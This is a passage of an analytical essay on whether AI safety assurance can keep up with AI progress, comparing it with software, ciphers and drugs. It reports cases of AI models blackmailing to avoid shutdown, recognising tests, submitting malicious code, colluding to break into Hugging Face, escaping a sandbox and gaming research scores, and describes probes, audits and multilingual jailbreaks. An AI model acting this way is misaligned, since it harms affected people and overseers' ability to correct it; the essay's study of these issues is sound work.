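If the dates were certain and the seven cases were a random sample of technologies, the true median method lag would very probably lie between the smallest and largest values, −16 and 44 years. Each case would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance of all seven falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. Leaving out the smallest and largest values narrows the range to between −8 and 11 years, but lowers the chance that it contains the true median to 87.5 per cent. For adoption lags, the range narrowed in the same way is 11 to 25 years.

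The real uncertainty is larger because the sample isn't random. Three of the cases come from cryptography and involved the same agency and many of the same researchers, and the two drug cases share a regulator. They probably contain about as much information as four independent cases. As with the history of boilers, choosing well-documented troubles makes the lags look long, leaving out abandoned technologies makes them look short, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

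The average method lag therefore can't be used to predict how long a new technology will go without a method. The adoption lag is a little more useful. When many organisations have to change their systems together, one or two decades is a reasonable first guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A single company that controls the whole product can move faster. Intel, for example, took at most eight years to make proof standard for arithmetic.

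## Is AI safety harder to assure than software, ciphers or drugs?

The methods that worked for software, ciphers and drugs relied on favourable conditions. Engineers could prove the seL4 kernel correct because they could write down what a kernel should do. Cryptographers could trust AES after years of failed attacks because a cipher works the same way whether or not it is under attack. Regulators could learn from thalidomide because they had time to change the rules before the next dangerous drug arrived.

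Most current work on AI safety concerns large language models. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until it predicts text and performs tasks well. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Developers and governments want assurance that a model won't, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, or work against its users when it could do so without being caught.

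| Condition | Software | Ciphers | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | For some programs | Yes | For one outcome at a time | Only for narrow tasks |
| Repeatable test | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly and on different patients | Yes, and cheaply |
| No reaction to being tested | Yes, unless someone programs it to cheat | Yes | Patients react, but blinding helps | No, for recent models |
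| Failures that people can survive and learn from | Usually | Usually, though leaked secrets stay leaked | Yes, for society as a whole | So far, but disputed for stronger models |
| Target that holds still | Until the next version | Yes | Yes | Saved weights do, products don't |

### Specifying what a model should not do

Cryptographers define a good cipher as one that no attack breaks faster than trying every key, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless conversation. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots and control systems, because it depends on context. In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the example of a model that writes a persuasive email without any information about whether the user wants it for marketing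 or for fraud.

Even some of the gravest AI risks lack agreed tests. In comments on a proposed federal framework for the most capable models, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. The framework also leaves "severe risk" undefined, even though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on the term.

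Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list in advance everything it should not do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare a model's output with. They may instead show only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, and those may never have been certified either.

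The contrast between AI and ordinary software is less sharp than it seems. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, points out that most programs also lack full specifications, and that engineers neglect the data their programs use. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike first explained, in essence, that it had checked the code in February and had changed only data since. An AI model's weights are also data, and they determine nearly all of its behaviour.

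An exact specification is possible when the task is narrow. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could state how it should respond to, say, a distant and much slower aircraft.

A language model has an exact specification too, but it doesn't define safe behavior. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to verify the software that runs these models for many customers at once. Its designers can state exactly what the software should compute, because the next word is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. Proving that the software computes this function would rule out many bugs and some attacks, but the same proof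 would hold for a model that gives people instructions for making nerve gas.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a programme they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
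- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require that blood sugar have at least a 99.99 per cent chance each day of staying above a dangerously low level. The verifier would have to show that the system's doses meet this requirement in every situation the equations allow. Nobody would need to understand how the system chose the doses, just as nobody had to verify the code that proposes registers in the CompCert compiler.

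*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to go far beyond such estimates and derive very strong guarantees about the real world. In the pump example, the proof would cover a blocked tube or an unusual illness only if the equations did. Researchers who searched verified software for bugs found them in the trusted base, which here would include a theory of the patient. For an assistant that advises millions of people, it would have to include a theory of what people do with advice.

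Steve Omohundro, who had proposed a similar programme with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that AI would soon create both a much greater need for formal methods and the means to apply them. He argued that engineers should design systems so that they can prove them safe. This is a good answer to the common objection that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do, because engineers don't have to write arbitrary programs. The seL4 team wrote their kernel with proof in mind, and Rust's compiler rejects code that it can't check. But nobody knows how to build something as capable as a large language model in a form that permits such proofs, and designing for proof doesn't make it any easier to describe the world correctly.

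Much of the practical work now goes into the software around AI. ARIA, the British research agency that funds Keystone, proposes in its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* to use AI to produce verified software, hardware and infrastructure. Its call for projects argued that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker can reject bad proofs. Some researchers remain more ambitious. A keynote abstract for PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, lists agents that provably obey formally specified constraints among the field's aims.

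Proofs about the surrounding software could still help control a model even if nobody can specify how the model itself should behave. "No program in this sandbox can connect to the internet" is an exact requirement, and a proof of it would hold whatever the model did. AI can already prove simpler properties of ordinary software, as Anthropic showed with 123 libraries. But people want AI agents to send emails, write code and spend money, and an agent can do harm through actions it is permitted to take.

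### Tests that models can recognise

AI models are in some ways the easiest of the four to test. An evaluator can restore the same model, replay the same conversation and change a single sentence, while a doctor who gives a patient streptomycin can't go back and see what would have happened without it.

In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). So a belief that the target was fictional probably doesn't explain the attack, unless the model didn't believe the institute.

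The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or only better at spotting tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the testing report published with the model in November 2026, also describes more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to extracts quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

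An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests that a model can behave much worse when it concludes that a situation is real than when it concludes that it is being tested. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they could learn that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else may account for part of the difference.

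Other products have recognised tests. Volkswagen programmed the software in millions of diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and turn the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Engineers had written the cheating into the code, where investigators could eventually find it. A language model can learn to notice a test without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI.

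The AI equivalent of a road test is to study models in real use or to build tests from records of that use. This is fairly easy for ordinary conversations but much harder for rare, dangerous situations, because an evaluator can't let a model run a real company's finances to see whether it steals. A realistic simulation with a live internet connection has its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a cipher.

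### What a passed test establishes

Governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that nobody could lose control of it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They argue that watching what a model does can't supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as one that never had a hidden objective.

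They accept that behavioural tests can measure bias or show that a model can do something dangerous. The difficulty is in using these tests to show that something is absent.

A calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model has a hidden objective, and *d* the probability that the tests would expose one if it existed. If the tests find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the probability falls to

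*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has a hidden objective is 10 per cent before testing. If the tests would expose nine hidden objectives in ten, a clean result lowers that probability to about 1 per cent. If they would expose only half, a clean result lowers it to about 5 per cent. If the model can recognise every test and behave well in it, the chance of detection, *d*, is zero and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

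Clean results are therefore some evidence, as long as models can't reliably recognise tests. They don't verify the absence of a hidden objective, as Seth and Sankarapu rightly say, but years of failed attacks on AES don't verify the absence of a weakness either, and people reasonably rely on AES. For a cipher, *d* depends on the skill of the attackers, which generally improves, whereas for an AI model it also depends on the model's skill at hiding, which may improve faster. Evaluators can estimate *d* by planting objectives in models and seeing whether other people find them, but a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

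### Looking inside the model

Evaluators with full access to a model can record every number inside it while it runs, but pharmacologists can't record everything that happens inside a patient. Evaluators can use these records to try to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being observed.

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a formula that takes a weighted sum of some of those numbers to estimate, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Even that accuracy may not be enough if deception is rare. If a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Somebody would have to examine about a hundred flagged answers to find each deceptive one.

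Other results suggest that greater access to a model helps auditors find problems. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The same year, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. This suggests that recognising the tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was, although the intervention could have disturbed other things too.

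Seth and Sankarapu don't think these methods are mature enough to settle the question alone. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers hoped would break a model's workings into understandable parts, have often done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. But probes have to learn from examples of deception, which are usually staged, so they might miss a kind that nobody has staged.

Independent evaluators mostly can't use these methods because they usually see only a model's behaviour and some documents. Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Doctors who suspected Vioxx was harmful were in a similar position. A regulator could remove this obstacle without any new science by requiring companies to give approved evaluators access to the model's weights.

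### Harms missing from the test list

An evaluation can also miss a harm because nobody thought to test for it. Gaikwad applies this point to *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into unsafe answers. Automated red-teaming now finds more failures on standard tests than people do, at lower cost. But developers set the list of harms beforehand, and searching that list faster will not reveal a harm that was left off it.

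Gaikwad tested this with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English collection, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. A translation program put the requests into five other languages, and another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright, because the model couldn't write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba whether or not it was willing to. The other 75 gave these results:

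| Language | Unsafe answers, 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers, 25 requests with added context |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 |

Requests in the five languages produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3 per cent), while those in English produced none out of 75. Gaikwad calculates that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 800 times. This probably overstates the certainty, because the 375 requests are the same 75 translated into five languages and so are not independent. By the rule of three, the true English rate could be as high as 4 per cent. Even so, all five languages had a higher rate of unsafe answers than English in the test.

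The causes are less clear. Some answers may have been marked unsafe because of errors in translation or by the judging model, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six in the last column. The experiment covers one small model, and stronger ones may do better or worse. It also only partly tests the argument, since the harms were already on the English list and only the language was new. A harm specific to Nigeria or India that an English-speaking team wouldn't think of would be a better test.

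Gaikwad considers whether developers could simply fix such harms as reports come in. This seems to help. In 2023 other researchers translated harmful requests into less common languages, and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 79 per cent of them. Gaikwad found a far lower rate, though on a different model. But databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so they are more likely to miss harms to people who speak other languages. Spontaneous reports of drug reactions have a similar weakness.

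Adding languages at least takes little time and computing power. Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer, whereas making up for the exclusion of women from early drug trials required new studies on people.

### Learning from failures when the product keeps changing

So far, people have survived the failures of AI models and learned from them. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by itself, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own testing until five days later, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece by the head of an AI company. An attacker better at hiding might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

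In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI failures to remain survivable. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations needed time to adapt. They expect the same delay before anyone trusts AI with the most consequential decisions, which would leave time to learn from smaller failures. They also think people can control AI without first ensuring that it has good goals, by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping ways to shut it off. They treat deception as an engineering problem and think defenders have an advantage because they can examine the model's internal workings.

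Boilers and drugs both became safer through experience, which supports part of this argument. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to adopt the system. Critics also argue that a sufficiently capable system could cause a disaster too large to learn from. Past accidents can't settle that dispute, because no accident of that kind has happened.

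Learning from a failure is also harder in AI than in ordinary software. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, because they often arise from the training data and how models learn. Developers can train a model not to repeat a mistake, but they can't point to a corrected line of code and show that the mistake is gone.

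The corrected model is then a different model. Vioxx was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so five years of trials all provided evidence about the same drug. If three million people have used an AI model without a certain kind of accident, that is good evidence about that version in similar use, but weaker evidence about the next version. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier can update the model without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one the company tested.

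Saved weights don't change, so a developer could in principle freeze a version and test it for years, as cryptographers did with AES. The obstacle is that customers would want something newer by the time the tests ended. NIST (2026) instead favors continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, an approach it says is supported by a mathematical proof, announced in June, that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI.

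Speed may also weaken decision-makers' understanding of the evidence. Developers increasingly present the evidence for a model as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Writing a good one used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can now lead to safety cases that nobody understands. The empty theorem in the xv6 project was a small example of this problem. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the argument themselves, but have not yet tried the tests they devised for this.

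### Anthropic's range of scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which declined to give a single answer on how hard the problem is. It described three kinds of scenario:

- **Optimistic:** Existing training methods, or modest extensions of them, are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. The main remaining dangers are deliberate misuse and social disruption.
- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
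- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so the most useful thing safety researchers can do is to show this and persuade the world to stop.

Later that year Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, turned the range into a five-point scale: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP (a computer science problem that had been unsolved for decades) and impossible. He preferred not to assume any one level of difficulty, and saw safety research as a way to handle progressively harder cases.

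Some AI safety measures are like the steamboat pressure test, which was delayed mostly by slow adoption. Developers could test in more languages and give evaluators more access as soon as they chose to or a law required it. A model that recognises its tests is harder to assure than any boiler, because evaluators can't assume it will behave the same way in use as it did in testing.

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, revisited Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought current models were fairly well aligned, meaning they mostly tried to do what their developers intended. But he didn't take this as strong evidence about the hardest part of the problem, overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check. The models' good behaviour is evidence against the view that even weak AI would be uncontrollable, though that was never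 the main worry.

Anthropic warned in 2023 that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that developers should assume they could be in one until they had good evidence otherwise. That evidence is harder to get when models can detect tests, because a dangerous model that behaves safely when tested would produce much the same results as a safe one until something went wrong.

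## How much time AI safety research has to catch up

Because AI models keep changing, it helps to measure a lag in model generations as well as in years. A developer that releases a new AI model every four months will have released six of them by the end of a two-year lag. At that rate, the historical lags convert as follows:

| Precedent | Years | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| First shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide to the 1938 drug law | 0.8 | 2 |
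| AES, from announcing the competition to the standard | 4 | 12 |
| Vioxx, from launch to withdrawal | 5 | 15 |
| Proof of chip arithmetic, from first method to routine use | 8 | 24 |
| Median adoption lag in the seven cases | 17 to 22 | 51 to 66 |

The four-month gap between models is an assumption, and some gaps are shorter. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. If a new model came out every two months, the numbers in the last column would double.

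Counting new models can also overstate the problem, because some assurance carries over from one model to the next. Evaluators can run an old test on a new model the day it is released, and engineers don't have to build a new sandbox for every release. The count therefore matters less than how much the models improve in that time.

### METR's estimate of the pace

A small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

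The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Calculation | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
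| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

If the main estimate is right, a two-year lag now spans nearly as much progress as a four-year lag did before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

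Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures by April, and attributed it to models trained to reason. Some acceleration is therefore fairly well supported, but its size and how much of it AI caused are less certain.

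The speed-up also surprised people who study the subject closely. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

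1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
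3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure must be higher, perhaps ten times.

The second step uses a very simple formula, so the result is only a rough guide. But it roughly agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The same formula would apply to safety research that needs experiments. Ten times the labour with the same computers would speed it up by a factor of √10, or about three. How computers are divided between the two kinds of research therefore matters a great deal. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the work before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own snapshot of how it allocates compute, and describes a plan to let outside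 evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

### Evaluators with days instead of weeks

METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were unusual. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that evaluators sometimes had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests in the time available.

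The tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark in which models have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid. Thirty of them would cost $1.5 million to $3 million before anyone ran a test. Meanwhile, models score so highly on the older benchmarks that the results are no longer very informative. METR's researchers have the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

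Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed most of this on the fact that companies give access voluntarily. Evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". METR acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised Anthropic's redactions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how late an outside check can arrive. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came nearly four months after 15 July, or about one model generation later.

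Company fees let the FDA hire more reviewers and halve its review times without weakening its standards. Money and a legal right of access would probably help AI evaluators in the same way, but they wouldn't solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose that assurance for today's models needs *B* more years of work, measured at the rate researchers managed before AI helped them. Each year they now do *a* years' worth of that work, while new models add *c* years' worth. The backlog shrinks by *a* − *c* a year, so it closes in

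*B* / (*a* − *c*) years

if *a* is larger than *c*, and never otherwise. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The following numbers are only an illustration, with *B* = 10:

| Work done per year, *a* | New work per year, *c* | What happens to the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | closes in 10 years |
| 4 | 2 | closes in 5 years |
| 2 | 2 | stays at 10 years' work |
| 2 | 4 | doubles in 5 years |

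In the first two rows, AI that doubles both rates halves the time needed to catch up. But if new work arrives faster than researchers can do it, doubling both rates makes the backlog grow twice as fast. A general speed-up therefore helps only if safety researchers were already reducing the backlog.

Even in the five years in the second row, developers would make 15 models at a rate of one every four months. If they stopped making new models, so that *c* fell to zero, the same researchers would finish in two and a half years. The researchers might work more slowly, though, if they were relying on each new model to help them.

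The model's biggest weakness is that it treats every year of work as interchangeable. Researchers could complete nine years' worth of routine testing and still have no way to detect a hidden objective.

### Can AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

AI has already sped up some parts of assurance. It has cut the human work needed for some software proofs from years to weeks, and automated red-teaming finds more failures on standard tests than people do. In these tasks, as in much of capability research, an automatic check such as a proof checker or a benchmark score shows immediately whether an attempt worked, so AI agents can try thousands of times without anyone reading the failures.

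Auditing a model for hidden objectives is harder to score. Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. It later built AI agents to audit the same model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent working alone found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Because agents are cheap to run in large numbers, even this success rate could be useful to an evaluator with only a few days.

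In April 2026 Anthropic went further and let AI agents do research of their own, an experiment it described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is better than they are. The score was the share of the strong model's potential that training on the weak model's flawed answers could recover:

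| Researchers | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| People, after seven days | 23% |
| Nine Claude agents, after five more days | 97% |

The agents' work cost about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no clear improvement. Some agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem, for example by finding ways to read off the right answers.

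This suggests that AI can greatly speed up safety research where people have found a good way to score results. Finding one is then a large part of the remaining work, as writing the specification is for proofs. Safety research also has a trust problem that capability research mostly avoids. Engineers can time a faster program built by an AI agent, but if the agent reports that a new model has no hidden objectives, they have to rely on the agent, which may be closely related to the model it checked.

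### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the extra investment that developers must make to keep a system safe, beyond what it costs to make it capable. There is an argument that this tax will rise and then fall as AI improves:

1. **The tax is fairly low for early systems.** A model about as capable as a person has few ways to cause a global catastrophe. It would struggle to build up power of its own or to compete with the companies trying to detect it.
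2. **It peaks at somewhat superhuman systems.** These could do enormous harm, and people would have little experience of controlling anything like them.
3. **It falls again for very advanced systems.** By then researchers, helped by AI, would have worked out general ways to build systems that are safe by design and need less supervision.

AI can change both the size of the safety tax and people's ability to meet it. Unlike better solar panels, better AI can help with research on its own safety. But if AI automates capability research before safety research, the tax goes up. This seems most likely in the middle period, because AI will do some kinds of research superbly and others poorly, and capability research has better measures of progress.

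Safety research could instead become easy to automate before capability research, which would lower the peak. A new way of building AI could also make earlier safety methods obsolete, which would raise the tax again. The third stage assumes that people are still in control after the second, and that the AI systems helping them can judge what is safe when nobody can test the answer.

AI agents broke into a real company during a test in the summer of 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that the safety tax is low even now. They did limited damage, though, which fits the claim that early systems are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. If the tax will peak later, developers and governments need to agree on how to pay for that peak before they reach it.

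### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

In the history of drugs, visible disasters often led to existing methods being written into law. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a visible and alarming failure. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

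The attack doesn't seem to have led to any new law by early December. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to contain their tests. The cost to Intel of replacing its chips had a similar effect on chipmakers.

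In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because of a separate incident in which an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company can change its own practice in days, but its competitors don't have to follow, and OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position.

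Five months is too short to judge the effect on legislation. The 1938 drug law took nine months, even though more than a hundred people had died. Nobody is known to have died because of the break-in, so it may put less pressure on legislators, even if it was a serious warning.

### State laws and drug-style licences

Three American states had acted on warnings about AI without waiting for a disaster. California's law was in force six months before the break-in, New York's governor had signed its law the previous December, and Illinois legislators almost certainly drafted theirs before the break-in.

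| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

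New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois audits the first that any state has required (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed the law requiring them in July 2026, so developers could release four or five more models before the audits begin.

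These laws require companies to disclose serious failures, which addresses some of the problems that kept outsiders from learning what was wrong with Vioxx and British cash machines. They don't set a level of safety that a model must reach. Developers write their own frameworks, and nobody has to approve a model before its release. In that respect the laws resemble the steamboat act of 1838, which required inspections but gave the inspectors no test to apply.

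A drug-style licence would make AI developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Since 1962, the FDA has not had to prove that a drug is dangerous to keep it off the market. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. *Safe before sale*, published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed an approval system modelled on the FDA's. A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

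The main difficulty with a licence is deciding what evidence to require. When the US Congress required proof that drugs worked, controlled trials had existed for 14 years. Nobody has an equally reliable test for hidden objectives, so a regulator would either approve models on weak evidence or approve none. But it could still require developers to give evaluators what they know how to use and often lack, such as time, access to a model's weights and permission to publish. Licences would also delay useful models, as drug approval delayed propranolol.

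A licence required only at release would come too late to prevent some harms. The Hugging Face agents, for example, caused harm during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios). Drug companies need the FDA's permission to begin trials on people, as well as to sell a drug. An AI regulator could likewise review a model during training, before developers use it inside the company.

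### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented these limits as a way to keep people in control while continuing to build better AI. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In terms of the backlog, this would hold down *c* until *a* caught up.

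A limit has to be set on something measurable, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had already suggested *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely continuations. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the *loss*. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict well, and that the many other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

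Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, sets out:

- Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results.
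- Developers can change the figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Figures for OpenAI's models support the first objection. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher AECI means more capability:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
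| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

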